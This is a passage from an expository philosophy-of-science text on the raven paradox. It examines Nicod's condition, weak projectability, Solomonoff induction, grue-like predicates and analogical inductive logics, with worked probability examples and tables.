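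When black ravens actually appear, their effect on the probability of H depends on how the prior treats programs that get stuck and print nothing more. Solomonoff's original prior counts these programs towards H, since they never print a non-black raven. Each new object rules out the programs that got stuck just before it. Leike and Hutter prove that, for this reason, an endless series of black ravens lowers the probability of H infinitely often, even as that probability tends to 1. If the prior is adjusted to give stuck programs no weight, the probability falls only finitely many times in any computable sequence, so the infinitely many failures come from a technical choice. The result about a black raven that breaks the pattern holds for both versions of the prior, so it is better evidence against Nicod's condition.

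For random sequences, their method does not determine whether a given object raises or lowers the probability of H. If each object is equally likely to be a black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven, the effect depends on the choice of universal computer, the objects that happen to come up, or both.

Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's condition, not Solomonoff's method. They cite Good's two worlds and add an example in which a collector of oddities owns a black raven. A visitor who knew nothing about ravens should not become more confident, on seeing it there, that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter argue that the raven paradox does not arise for Solomonoff induction because Nicod's condition, on which the paradox depends, fails there. This blocks the general argument for the paradox, but its conclusion can still hold in particular cases. Under the adjusted prior, a person who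 sees only green apples will, from some point on, become more confident with each further apple that all ravens are black.

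## The conflict between weak projectability and Nicod's condition

The failures of Nicod's condition so far depend on particular kinds of prior. Afshar and Sunehag also describe a case where the condition fails under every prior that satisfies weak projectability, which occurs when the observer's background knowledge includes which objects are ravens but nothing about their colours.

Suppose reliable labels on three closed boxes show that boxes 1 and 2 each hold a raven and box 3 holds a shoe. D consists of these three facts, and since each is about a single object, weak projectability applies. Let H be "all ravens are black". Given D, H is equivalent to "objects 1 and 2 are both black". In general, if objects 1 to k are F and the rest are not, according to D, then "all F are G" is equivalent to "objects 1 to k are all G". The shoe cannot refute H, so its colour matters only if it changes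 what the observer expects of the ravens.

### What weak projectability implies

Afshar and Sunehag's Theorem 4.1 derives three results from weak projectability. With ravens and blackness as the example, they are:

- If a raven turns out to be black, H becomes more probable.
- If a non-raven turns out to be black, H does not become less probable.
- If a non-raven turns out not to be black, H does not become more probable.

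The proof uses the chain rule, which expresses the probability that several objects are all black as a product. With k ravens,

pr(H given D) = pr(1 is black, given D) × pr(2 is black, given 1 is black and D) × … × pr(k is black, given 1 to k − 1 are black and D)

1. Suppose the shoe turns out to be black. The observer must now add this fact to the background knowledge in every factor. Facts such as "1 is black" concern single objects, so weak projectability applies to each factor in turn. No factor falls, so the product doesn't fall either.
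2. Suppose instead that the shoe is not black. Before anyone opened the box, each factor was a weighted average of the values it would have after a black shoe and after a non-black one. Since a black shoe would not lower the factor, a non-black shoe cannot raise it. So H does not become more probable.
3. Now suppose raven k turns out to be black. H then requires only that the other k − 1 ravens be black. By the reasoning in step 1, this is at least as probable as it was before. It was already more probable than H, because raven k might have been the exception, so the probability of H rises.

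The increase in step 3 comes at least partly from removing a possible counterexample, so it occurs even if the ravens' colours have no bearing on one another.

### Two ravens and a shoe

To put numbers on the example, suppose that every object has the same unknown chance of being black, whether or not it is a raven, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use a standard formula for this prior. The probability of a particular series of s black and f non-black objects is

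s! × f! / (s + f + 1)!

where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, and 0! is 1.

The probability that both ravens are black is 2!/3! = 1/3. The probability that both are black and the shoe is not is 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12. The shoe itself has a 1/2 chance of not being black, so a white shoe leaves H with probability 1/12 divided by 1/2, or 1/6. The other results follow in the same way:

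| What the observer finds | Probability that both ravens are black |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3 |
| A black raven | 2/3 |
| A black shoe | 1/2 |
| A white shoe | 1/6 |
| A white raven | 0 |

The white shoe halves the probability of H because it suggests that things in general, including ravens, are less often black, which is an odd way to reason about birds. The prior satisfies weak projectability for "black", which is all the proof needs, but not for "black if and only if it is a raven". That predicate is true of black ravens and of white shoes, yet finding the white shoe lowers the probability that the bird in box 1 is black from 1/2 to 1/3, so one instance of the predicate makes another less probable.

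If weak projectability has to hold for both predicates, the shoe's colour is irrelevant to the ravens' colour, just as applying the rule to both "green" and "grue" made early emeralds irrelevant to late ones. H then keeps its initial probability whatever colour the shoe is.

### The white shoe and Nicod's condition

Under Nicod's condition, the white shoe should raise the probability of H, as in the raven paradox. Weak projectability allows that probability to fall or stay the same but not to rise, so no prior can satisfy both rules here.

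One could weaken Nicod's condition to require only that a positive case not lower the probability of the generalisation. The condition would then be compatible with weak projectability in this example, but only for observers who treat the shoe's colour as irrelevant to H. Under strong projectability for "black", the white shoe must lower the probability of H, so even the weakened condition fails.

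In *The Paradox of Confirmation*, Fitelson (2006), like Hempel in his flame test, distinguishes learning about a completely unknown object from learning the colour of something already known not to be a raven. He argues that the second is clearly irrelevant to whether all ravens are black, because a known shoe, for example, could never have been a counterexample. He reports that Maher's probability models give exactly this result.

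That is true of Maher's 1999 model, but not quite of his 2004 model. With the settings used above for the 2004 model's counterexample, the probability of H is 99.940 per cent once the observer knows that an object is not a raven. Learning that the object is also not black lowers this to 99.939 per cent. The decrease is negligible, but neither model gives the increase that Nicod's condition requires.

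### When the observer knows the colours first

The conflict so far has involved "non-black" and "non-raven", the predicates that Quine wanted to exclude. But it also arises for "raven" and "black" when the observer knows the colour of every object but not its kind.

Suppose the labels on the boxes now give only the colour of their contents. Boxes 1 and 2 hold things that are not black, and box 3 holds something black. H, "all ravens are black", is then equivalent to "neither 1 nor 2 is a raven". Finding a raven in box 3 cannot refute H, and by weak projectability for "raven" it cannot make ravens less likely in the other boxes. So a black raven cannot confirm H.

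If every object has the same unknown chance of being a raven, and all values are equally likely, the numbers mirror the earlier ones:

| What the observer finds | Probability that no non-black thing is a raven |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3 |
| A non-black non-raven | 2/3 |
| A black non-raven | 1/2 |
| A black raven | 1/6 |
| A non-black raven | 0 |

This version is more damaging to Nicod's condition because it uses the most familiar positive case. It also does not need the equivalence condition, since it applies Nicod's condition directly to "all ravens are black".

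A short proof with two objects shows the source of the conflict. Suppose D states that *a* is black and *b* is not, but does not specify their kinds. Suppose also that D describes any other objects completely, and that none of them is a non-black raven.

1. Only *b* could still be a non-black raven, so H is equivalent to "*b* is not a raven".
2. By Nicod's condition, finding that *a* is a raven must raise the probability of H. So it must make *b* less likely to be a raven.
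3. By weak projectability, finding that *a* is a raven must not make *b* less likely to be a raven.

So anyone who follows Nicod's condition here has to treat one raven as evidence against another. The proof works for any F and G and any population of at least two objects, as long as the prior gives every possible arrangement positive probability. Because it uses only one pair of predicates, no such prior can satisfy both rules even for a single pair.

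### Knowing only how many ravens there are

A defender of Nicod's condition could object that in these examples the observer already knows either the object's kind or its colour. Someone who opens a box labelled "shoe", for instance, learns only a colour. Perhaps the condition should apply only when the observer knows neither beforehand.

One version of Afshar and Sunehag's result meets this objection. In it, the observer knows how many ravens there are, but not which objects they are. Theorem 4.2 shows that if the prior is exchangeable, H has the same probability, both before and after the observation, as it would if the observer had a list of the ravens.

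Their example has three objects, exactly two of which are ravens. Suppose object 3 turns out to be a black raven.

1. The other raven must be object 1 or object 2.
2. Swapping the names of objects 1 and 2 turns one of these possibilities into the other. It doesn't change H, the number of ravens, or anything the observer has learned about object 3.
3. By exchangeability, the two possibilities are therefore equally probable. The probability that H is true and object 1 is the other raven also equals the probability that H is true and object 2 is.
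4. So H has the same probability whichever object is the other raven, and learning which one it is would make no difference to H.

The same argument works for larger populations. If 3 of 10 objects are ravens and we have found one of them, the other two could be any of 36 pairs. Swapping names can turn any of these pairs into any other.

When the number of ravens is fixed, finding one gives the observer no reason to think that ravens are more common than expected. This removes the effect that made black ravens count against H in Good's and Maher's examples. Finding a raven also makes each other object less likely to be a raven, which violates weak projectability for "raven". This doesn't affect the proof, which uses the rule only for "black".

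Theorem 4.3 combines these results, and Afshar and Sunehag set out the consequences in a table. WP stands for weak projectability and NC for Nicod's condition.

| Object found | Observer knows the number of ravens | Observer knows the number of non-black things |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | WP and NC: H rises | WP: H does not rise. NC: H rises |
| Non-black non-raven | WP: H does not rise. NC: H rises | WP and NC: H rises |
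| Black non-raven | WP: H does not fall. NC: no verdict | WP: H does not fall. NC: no verdict |
| Non-black raven | Refutes H | Refutes H |

They prefer another rule, reasoning by analogy, which yields a result only in the two cells where H rises under both rules. They think people's ordinary judgements match weak projectability when the number of ravens is fixed, but don't fully match either rule when the number of non-black things is fixed. They explain this by saying that people tend to have the first situation in mind, because it is much easier to estimate the number of ravens than the number of non-black things.

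A defender of Nicod's condition could restrict it further by excluding knowledge of totals, since a total links the properties of different objects. The condition would then apply only when D consists of facts about single objects and leaves both the kind and the colour of *a* open. With both restrictions, the contradiction disappears. For instance, the uniform distribution satisfies both weak projectability and this narrow form of Nicod's condition, though nobody who uses it can learn from experience.

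The narrow form still fails for many priors, including some close to the one in the labelled-boxes example. Suppose D is empty, and the observer is 99 per cent sure that box 1 holds a raven, 99 per cent sure that box 2 does, and 99 per cent sure that box 3 does not. Errors are independent of one another and of the colours. If every object again has the same unknown chance of being black, the prior probability of H is 33.6 per cent. Finding a white shoe in box 3 lowers it to 17.0 per cent, even though the observer was not certain of the object's kind or colour beforehand.

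### When the size of the population is unknown

The theorems assume that the observer knows how many objects the universe contains, which is unrealistic for ravens and shoes. Afshar and Sunehag replace this assumption with a probability distribution over its possible sizes. The observer might know only that the universe contains between 10^10 and 10^1000 objects.

They also assume that the new observation doesn't change the probabilities of these sizes. Their verdicts then carry over, because the probability of H is the average of its probabilities for each size, weighted by the probabilities of the sizes. If a black raven raises the probability of H for every size without changing the weights, it raises the average too. The same reasoning works when the probability of H falls for every size or stays the same for every size.

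This assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose there are exactly two ravens, and the population is equally likely to have 4 or 10 members. A given object has a 2/4 chance of being a raven in the smaller population and a 2/10 chance in the larger. Finding that it is a raven therefore raises the probability of the smaller population from 1/2 to 5/7. This shift doesn't affect the confirmation of H in the example with one unknown chance of blackness, because observing a black raven raises the probability of H from 1/3 to 2/3 for either population size.

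The result can change if the observer links the size of the population to the colours of the ravens. Suppose a reserve has exactly two ravens and is equally likely to have 4 or 1,000 birds in total. If it has 4, a separate toss of a fair coin decides each raven's colour, so the probability of H is 25 per cent. If it has 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that both ravens are black, and otherwise both are white. The overall probability of H is therefore 57.5 per cent.

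A random bird turns out to be a black raven. This raises the probability of H from 25 to 50 per cent if the reserve is small, and from 90 to 100 per cent if it is large. But a random bird is far more likely to be a raven in the small reserve, so the probability that the reserve is the small one is now over 99 per cent. The overall probability of H falls to about 50.4 per cent. So the extension to unknown sizes holds under Afshar and Sunehag's assumption, or if H is equally probable for every size, but not in general.

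### How the observer came across the object

Statisticians approach the same cases by asking how the sample was obtained. In *A nonBayesian view of Hempel's paradox of the ravens*, Pawitan (2021) analyses the raven paradox without prior probabilities. He considers how probable an observation would be under each possible composition of the population, and counts it as evidence for the compositions that would make it more probable.

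His example replaces ravens with old people, and blackness with vaccination. "All old people are vaccinated" is equivalent to "all unvaccinated people are young". An unvaccinated young person is the counterpart of a white shoe. Whether meeting one supports the claim about old people depends on how the meeting came about.

If the investigator picked the person from a list of young people, the observation is evidence only about how many young people are vaccinated. Even if 10,000 people picked from this list were all unvaccinated, that would be no evidence about the old. This corresponds to opening a box labelled "shoe", and Pawitan's answer agrees with Fitelson's. If the investigator instead used a list of unvaccinated people, and 10,000 people picked from it were all young, that would be strong evidence that every old person is vaccinated. This corresponds to opening a box labelled "not black",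 where Nicod's condition and weak projectability agree that a non-raven supports H.

Pawitan also considers someone picked at random from the whole population. If the investigator knows only that half the population is old, picking an unvaccinated young person is still no evidence about old people. But suppose the investigator also knows that 60 per cent of the population is vaccinated. Then all old people are vaccinated exactly when the unvaccinated 40 per cent are all young. An unvaccinated young person is most likely to be picked in that case, so picking one supports the claim that all old people are vaccinated.

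The same thing happens with the three boxes if the observer knows both totals. Suppose exactly two of the objects are ravens, exactly one is not black, and every arrangement is equally probable. The non-black object is the non-raven with probability 1/3, so H starts at 1/3. Observing a white shoe makes H certain, because the shoe is the only non-black object.

Nicod's condition gives the right result in this special case because the number of non-black things is fixed, so finding one makes others less likely, just as the first execution made execution less likely for the remaining captives. Weak projectability for "black" therefore fails, and the proof of Theorem 4.1 does not apply. Pawitan thinks this case corresponds to the standard Bayesian answer to the raven paradox, but doubts that people who casually notice things around them know both proportions. If they don't, the standard answer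 gives them no reason to treat white shoes as evidence about ravens.

### A bag with four non-black things

Afshar and Sunehag describe a bag of objects to support their claim that intuition sides with weak projectability. An observer knows that exactly four things in the bag are not black, so there are only four possible counterexamples to "all ravens in the bag are black".

If a green apple comes out of the bag, only three of the four possible counterexamples to H remain. The apple may also make the observer think that ravens are rarer in the bag. Both effects favour H. If a black raven comes out instead, all four possible counterexamples remain, because the raven was never one of them, and the observer may think that ravens are more common. Afshar and Sunehag conclude that the apple should confirm H and the black raven should not.

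If every object in the bag has the same unknown chance of being a raven, and all values of that chance are equally likely, H has a prior probability of 1/5. Observing the apple raises this to 2/5, and observing the black raven lowers it to 1/15.

Rathmanner and Hutter use a similar example to show that the raven paradox isn't entirely absurd. A bucket holds blocks that are square or triangular, and red or blue. Someone who has drawn a few red squares wonders whether all the square blocks are red, and then draws several blue triangles. Rathmanner and Hutter think the triangles should support the hypothesis, because the more blocks turn out not to be blue squares, the less likely it is that the bucket contains any blue squares.

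This reasoning works because the observer didn't know that a blue block would be triangular until it came out. If the observer could see the shapes beforehand but not the colours, a block already seen to be a triangle could not have turned out to be a blue square. Finding that it was blue would then not support the hypothesis, and might count against it by suggesting that blue is common. Judgements about such containers therefore depend on what the observer knows in advance, as Afshar and Sunehag's table implies.

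### Seven million non-black things

Afshar and Sunehag concede that their example won't persuade everyone. If an observer learns that there are exactly seven million non-black things instead of four, someone might still think that a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black.

The prior that gave sensible results for the bag gives strange ones here. If every object has the same unknown chance of being a raven, and all values of that chance are equally likely, the probability that none of the seven million is a raven starts at about 1 in 7 million. Observing one black raven divides that probability by 3.5 million. Rathmanner and Hutter criticise priors of this kind for making generalisations too hard to confirm. In a population of a million ravens, for example, if the first thousand observed were all black, the probability that every raven is black would be only 0.1 per cent.

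They consider reserving half of the prior probability for a generalisation having no exceptions. This helps when the observer examines only ravens, but not here. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 1/2 to there being no ravens and spreads the rest evenly as before. H then starts at just over 50 per cent. A black raven shows that ravens exist, and the probability of H falls to about 1 in 25 trillion, a more extreme drop than in the case of Good's baby.

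The person in the objection is probably thinking instead that animals of the same kind often have similar colours. Suppose that, after learning the colours of all objects, an observer is sure that ravens share one colour, and thinks it equally likely to be black or white. The observer is also sure that if ravens are white, at least one of the seven million non-black things is a raven. Observing a single black raven then raises the probability of H from 1/2 to 1, however many non-black things there are.

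This observer violates weak projectability for "raven". The observer infers from the black raven that no non-black thing is a raven, so finding one raven makes a raven less likely elsewhere. Afshar and Sunehag reply that such an observer is relying on hidden background knowledge. The knowledge that animals of one kind tend to share a colour links different objects, so D cannot contain it, but it can still shape the prior. They would not be surprised if, for people with this knowledge, Nicod's condition held for "raven" and "black" but not for "non-black" and "non-raven". They leave it to readers to decide which results are intuitive.

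The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Afshar and Sunehag want to judge rules of induction by how they work with reasonable priors and background knowledge like ours, and most people know that birds of one species tend to look alike. Given this knowledge, a black raven can support "all ravens are black" even for someone who already knows the colour of everything, so weak projectability is the rule to give up. The same knowledge does not support Nicod's condition in the case of the labelled shoe, because ravens' resemblance to one another gives no reason to expect the shoe's colour to match or differ from theirs.

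## Inference from one kind to another, and reasoning by analogy

The proof that a white shoe cannot support "all ravens are black" assumes that finding a black shoe never makes a raven less likely to be black. Afshar and Sunehag obtain this assumption by applying weak projectability to "black" across objects of every kind. Exchangeability does not guarantee the assumption, and some ordinary background beliefs contradict it.

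### Two rates of blackness

In the example with three labelled boxes, two holding ravens and one a shoe, H is true exactly when both ravens are black. The earlier calculation gave every object the same unknown chance of being black. Suppose instead that ravens have one unknown chance of being black and other things have another, and that for each chance all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. H then starts at 1/3, and the effect of the shoe depends on how the observer thinks the two chances are related:

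| Relation between the two chances | H after a black raven | H after a black shoe | H after a white shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are equal | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| They are independent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One is 1 minus the other | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

To check the last row, let θ be the chance that a raven is black, which is also the chance that a shoe is not black. The probability that both ravens are black and the shoe is white is θ³, which averages 1/4 over all values of θ. The average probability that the shoe is white is 1/2. Dividing 1/4 by 1/2 gives 1/2, the probability that both ravens are black given that the shoe is white.

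All three priors are exchangeable if, before anyone reads the labels, each box independently has the same known chance of holding a raven. In the third case, "black" is weakly projectable until the observer reads the labels, but not afterwards.

An observer can also be unsure how the two chances are related. If s is the probability that they are equal and o the probability that they are opposite, seeing a white shoe changes the probability of H from 1/3 to 1/3 + (o − s)/6. So the shoe supports H if the observer thinks the chances are more likely to be opposite than equal.

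Sometimes the fact that one kind lacks a property is evidence that another kind has it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two football teams wears black and which wears white. Seeing a visiting player in white then makes it certain that all the home players are in black. Weak projectability for "wears black" would forbid this inference, while Nicod's condition, applied to "whoever is not in black is not a home player", gives the right result.

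For ravens and shoes, the most natural assumption is that their colours are independent, because the dye in shoes has nothing to do with the pigment in feathers. The premise is then true, but only because weak projectability allows equality. The white shoe does not change the probability of H, which agrees with Fitelson's view that the colour of a known shoe is irrelevant.

### "Matched", a predicate built like "grue"

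An object is "matched" if it is a raven and black, or not a raven and not black. This is the predicate "black if and only if it is a raven", which already caused a problem for the prior with a single chance of blackness. It has the same form as "grue" when "grue" is defined as "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and not green", with "raven" in place of "examined before t" and "black" in place of "green".

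Afshar and Sunehag do not discuss what follows from projecting "matched", but their rule covers every combination of "raven" and "black", and their proof works for this predicate too.

1. The observer knows which objects are ravens. A raven is matched exactly when it is black, so H is equivalent to "both ravens are matched".
2. A white shoe is matched. By weak projectability for "matched", finding it cannot make the ravens less likely to be matched, so H does not become less probable.
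3. A black shoe is not matched, so finding it cannot make H more probable.

The two predicates give opposite limits for shoes and the same result for ravens:

| Object found | Weak projectability for "black" | Weak projectability for "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| Black raven | H rises | H rises |
| Black shoe | H does not fall | H does not rise |
| White shoe | H does not rise | H does not fall |

If we replace the weak inequality with the strong one, so that one matched object always makes another more likely to be matched, then a white shoe and a black raven each raise the probability of H. The same happens when the observer knows the colours but not the kinds, because H is then equivalent to "every non-black object is matched". Strong projectability for "matched" therefore agrees with Nicod's condition on both "all ravens are black" and "whatever is not black is not a raven". In these two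 situations, choosing between Nicod's condition and weak projectability amounts to choosing which predicate to project from one group of objects to the other.

The choice between "black" and "matched" makes no difference within a single group. "Matched" means "black" among ravens and "not black" among non-ravens, and weak projectability holds for a predicate whenever it holds for its complement. The two predicates differ only in what shoes indicate about ravens, or ravens about shoes.

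"Matched" mentions no time or place, so Carnap's idea of projecting only purely qualitative properties does not exclude it. Someone who started with "matched" could define "black" as "matched if a raven, and not matched otherwise". Quine could exclude "matched" because black ravens and white shoes do not resemble one another, and Goodman because hardly anybody has projected it. They excluded "grue" for the same reasons.

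### Are the two paradoxes the same?

Boyce, developing a suggestion by Roger Rosenkrantz, uses the same predicate under the name "blaven" to argue that Goodman's and Hempel's paradoxes are equivalent. Half of the argument reduces the riddle to the raven paradox, because on Hempel's theory early green emeralds support a claim about later ones in the same way that apples support a claim about ravens.

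The other half starts from ravens. Suppose someone who does not know what colour ravens are has seen many birds of other species, all of them brown. They would naturally guess that ravens are brown too. But none of the birds was black and none was a raven, so by Hempel's theory the birds support "all ravens are black". The birds are also all blaven, and if every bird is blaven, every raven is black. Boyce adds a version of "blaven" that requires the other birds to be brown, along with a companion predicate for the reverse pattern, and shows that "black" and "brown" can be defined from the new pair as easily as the new pair can be defined from them. This reproduces Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue".

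If the paradoxes are equivalent, a solution to one should solve the other equally well, and Boyce tests this on three proposals. Quine's principle that the complement of a projectable predicate is not projectable deals with "non-raven" but not with "examined before t", since neither that predicate nor its complement picks out a natural kind. In both paradoxes, Quine must therefore rely on judgments about which things form kinds.

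Israel Scheffler proposed that a white shoe's support for "all ravens are black" is harmless because the shoe equally supports "all ravens are non-black", whereas a black raven refutes the second claim. Boyce replies by supposing that every raven seen so far is black and has at most 10,000 feathers. These ravens support "all black ravens have at most 10,000 feathers", which implies that a raven with 10,001 feathers is not black. They also support the claim that such a raven is black, and none of them can refute either claim. If Scheffler's answer were complete, people would have no reason to expect the next raven to be black if it had 10,001 feathers.

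Hempel's own answer was that an object gives no support to a claim if the observer already knows the object could not be a counterexample. Boyce extends this to emeralds. Anyone who examines an emerald before t usually knows the date, and so knows that the emerald cannot refute a claim about emeralds examined later. That would also block direct support for the claim that later emeralds are green, so Boyce lets the examined emerald support that claim indirectly, by supporting "all emeralds are green". To rule out the same indirect support through "all emeralds are grue", Boyce appeals to what people can observe directly. They see that a stone is green and infer from the date that it is grue, just as they see that a bird is brown and infer that it is blaven.

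Boyce argues convincingly that the two cases share a form, and working through the probabilities confirms it. Projecting "green" and "grue" together makes early emeralds irrelevant to late ones, and projecting "black" and "matched" together makes shoes irrelevant to ravens. But most people would accept that shoes are irrelevant to ravens, while hardly anyone would accept that early emeralds are irrelevant to late ones.

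Boyce attributes this difference to the examples rather than to the paradoxes. If a collection contains only emeralds and reptiles, and someone has examined all the emeralds before t but none of the reptiles, the emeralds' colour seems irrelevant to the reptiles' colour. But the colour of brown birds does seem relevant to the colour of ravens. Boyce's examples suggest that no list of good predicates could settle such cases, because "brown" is worth projecting to ravens from other birds but not from shoes.

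In *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, Hooker also thinks it very unlikely that "grue" creates a formal difficulty for Hempel, but finds that it creates a serious informal difficulty for every theory of confirmation.

### Projecting a property across another

Maher had a notion for this kind of step. In *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation*, he distinguished absolute projectability, which is the strong inequality, from projectability across another predicate. A property φ is projectable across ψ if

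pr(b is φ, given a is φ and ψ, and b is not ψ) > pr(b is φ, given b is not ψ)

"Black" is projectable across "raven" if finding a black raven makes it more probable that something known not to be a raven is black. This relative notion fits Goodman's riddle better than absolute projectability, because the riddle concerns the inference from emeralds examined before t to the others. "Green" and "grue" can both be absolutely projectable as long as nobody knows the examination dates, but they cannot both be projectable across "examined before t".

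"Black" and "matched" cannot both be projectable across "raven". A black raven is matched, but a non-raven is matched if and only if it is not black. So if a black raven makes a given non-raven more likely to be black, it makes that object less likely to be matched.

In Maher's 2004 probability model, finding a black raven makes it more likely that a non-raven is black. With the settings of his counterexample to Nicod's condition, a thing known not to be a raven has a 10 per cent chance of being black, and finding a black raven raises this to 25 per cent. The model gives half its weight to the possibility that being a raven and being black are independent. If they are, every object provides evidence about the overall frequency of blackness, and the chance rises to 40 per cent. If they are not, the black raven makes no difference to non-ravens, and the chance stays at 10 per cent.

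Simon Huttegger criticises this model in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*. Maher wanted black ravens to count as similar to black non-ravens because they share a property, but Huttegger sees no direct connection between that aim and giving weight to independence. Someone could put all of that weight on the case in which the four combinations of raven and black are equally common, and observing a black raven would then have no effect on predictions about non-ravens. Someone could also make similar combinations support each other without giving any weight to independence. The weight on independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for what Maher wanted.

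### Reasoning by analogy

Afshar and Sunehag avoid the step between kinds by comparing only objects that share a property. They call their rule reasoning by analogy, and they adapt it from Maher:

pr(b is G, given b is F, a is F and G, and D) > pr(b is G, given b is F and D)

If b is known to be a raven, learning that a is a black raven makes it more probable that b is black. The proposed justification for the rule is the uniformity of nature, since things alike in one respect are likely to be alike in others.

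In the example with labelled boxes, the rule implies that a black raven confirms H, for two reasons. It removes one possible exception, which by itself would raise H from 1/3 to 1/2. It also makes the other raven more likely to be black, and this brings H to 2/3. (The proof applies the rule to a raven whose kind the observer already knows. The definition, read strictly, excludes such background knowledge, so the rule needs the broader reading.)

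The rule has no consequence for the shoe, because H depends only on the ravens and the shoe is not one. If the observer instead knows which objects are not black, the rule applies to those objects, with "non-black" as F and "non-raven" as G. A non-black object that turns out not to be a raven then confirms H. These are the two cases in which weak projectability and Nicod's condition agree, so reasoning by analogy never conflicts with either.

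This agreement depends on which predicate replaces F. If F is "object in one of the boxes", which is true of everything in the example, reasoning by analogy for "black" becomes strong projectability for "black". A white shoe must then make H less probable, and the conflict with Nicod's condition returns. Afshar and Sunehag's formal language contains only "raven" and "black", and their rule is safe as long as they use it only for those two predicates and their negations. A general rule would have to specify whether to reason from ravens to ravens, from birds to birds or from things to things.

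### Mistaking the rule for Nicod's condition

Afshar and Sunehag conjecture that Nicod's condition seems plausible because people confuse it with reasoning by analogy. The sentence "an object that is F and G confirms that any object that is F is G" can mean that the object raises the probability that all Fs are G, which is Nicod's condition. It can also mean that, for each object separately, the object raises the probability that it is G if it is F. "If" is ambiguous too. "If b is a raven, b is black" may mean that b is not a non-black raven, or it may concern how probable it is that b is black, supposing that b is a raven.

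In Maher's counterexample, the two readings give opposite results. Finding one black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 99.85 to 89.95 per cent, but if b is known to be a raven, it raises the probability that b is black from 10 to 70 per cent. Someone asked whether a black raven supports "ravens are black" could reasonably think of the second change and say yes.

The conjecture is plausible, but Afshar and Sunehag offer no experiments on how people understand the sentence. Maher's explanation, that people confuse the condition with learning the colour of a known raven, could also be right for some people.

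Reasoning by analogy also avoids the usual derivation of the raven paradox, because the probability that a raven is black can differ greatly from the probability that a non-black thing is not a raven. Suppose a collection of 1,000 things contains one black raven, one white raven, 899 other non-black things and 99 other black things. Of the 900 non-black things, 99.9 per cent are not ravens, but only half the ravens are black. So observing a non-black apple can raise the probability that the next non-black thing is not a raven without affecting the probability that the next raven is black.

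Afshar and Sunehag go further and say that their rule does not share the shortcomings of Nicod's condition, such as supporting the paradoxical conclusion about apples. But by their own results, the rule does support that conclusion when the observer knows how many things are not black, though they find it reasonable in that case.

The rule also fails in Good's example of the two worlds, in which the world with many more ravens contains a white one. Given that b is a raven, it has a 99.909 per cent chance of being black. Learning that a is a black raven reduces this to 99.901 per cent, mainly because it makes the world with more ravens more probable. The drop is tiny, but it is contrary to the rule. Reasoning by analogy is therefore another restriction on priors, which sensible background beliefs can violate.

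### Green and grue again

Reasoning by analogy cannot hold for both "green" and "grue" once the examination dates are known. Let F be "emerald", and let D include the facts that a was examined before t and b was not. Among emeralds the rule becomes strong projectability, so the two-emerald proof applies. If every emerald is green or blue, learning that a is green, and therefore grue, would have to make b both more likely to be green and more likely to be blue, which is impossible. Weak projectability allows the emeralds to be irrelevant to each other, but the strict inequality does not. The rule is therefore consistent only if G is limited to certain predicates.

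The same is true of F. Let F be "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later, and let G be "green". If the rule applies, a green emerald examined today raises the probability that a rose examined after t will be green. Restricting inferences to a single kind does not help until someone has decided what counts as a kind.

In *The Paradox of Analogy*, Botting (2012) finds that one type of analogical argument follows a pattern that confirmation theorists consider paradoxical at best. Botting looks for conditions under which such arguments are sound, though not necessarily strong, and denies that they belong to a form of reasoning separate from deduction and induction.

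### Analogy in Carnap's tradition

Carnap's formula for the probability that the next object is of a given kind uses only the number of objects of that kind and the total number observed, so it cannot take account of similarity between kinds. If pink is closer to red than green is, a red flower should arguably be more probable after a pink flower than after a green one, but the formula gives the same probability in both cases. Maher notes that Carnap knew this and thought the formula appropriate where such similarities do not matter.

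Brian Skyrms proposed averaging several versions of Carnap's formula, each with different starting probabilities. Huttegger illustrates this with a wheel of fortune. When the wheel stops at one number, the neighbouring numbers become more probable too, because the result gives more weight to the versions that assign high probabilities to that part of the wheel. The probabilities remain exchangeable, and the influence of the neighbours fades as people learn how often each number comes up.

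De Finetti weakened exchangeability. Someone tossing two similar coins may think that the order of each coin's tosses does not matter, without being willing to swap a toss of one coin for a toss of the other. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. Each coin then has its own unknown chance of landing heads, and the person's beliefs about how the two chances are related determine what they can infer about one coin from tosses of the other. The three priors for ravens and shoes have this structure, with kinds in place of coins.

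In de Finetti's approach, too, the influence of one group on the other usually fades as more of the other is observed. Suppose ravens and shoes either have the same chance of being black or have independent chances, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Before any ravens are seen, a black shoe raises the probability that a raven is black from 50 to 58 per cent. After 98 ravens have been seen, half of them black, a first black shoe raises it only from 50 to 50.25 per cent.

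Huttegger wanted a logic in which the influence can last, and derived one from a short list of assumptions. There are two types of object, such as ravens and shoes, and at least three possible outcomes, such as black, white and brown. The main assumption is that the probability of an outcome for the next object of a given type depends only on how often that outcome has occurred in each type and on how many objects of each type people have observed. A second assumption is a weakened form of partial exchangeability. Others ensure that every finite sequence is possible, that learning which types will come later gives no information about the next outcome, and that people can learn from experience about each type. For an endless series, it follows that the probability that the next raven is black is

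(r + βs + α) / (R + βS + A)

Here r is the number of black ravens observed out of R ravens, and s is the number of black shoes out of S shoes. The positive number α is the starting weight for black, A is the total starting weight for all the colours, and β determines how much the evidence from shoes counts towards conclusions about ravens.

One can picture the formula as two urns of coloured balls, one for ravens and one for shoes. Whenever someone draws a ball from the shoe urn, they return it with another of the same colour and add a ball of that colour, with weight β, to the raven urn. Draws from the raven urn follow the same rule, with the urns swapped and a separate weight in place of β.

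Suppose each of the three colours has a starting weight of 1, so a raven has a 1/3 chance of being black. If β is 0.5, seeing one black shoe raises that chance to 1.5/3.5, or 43 per cent, and seeing one white shoe instead lowers it to 1/3.5, or 29 per cent. If β is 0, the shoes have no effect.

Huttegger proves that β cannot be negative. Observing a black shoe can therefore never make a raven less likely to be black, and the assumptions imply weak projectability between types for each colour. The football example does not fit this logic, because seeing a visitor in white makes it certain that the home team is in black. A longer companion paper proves the result for any finite number of types and for finite series.

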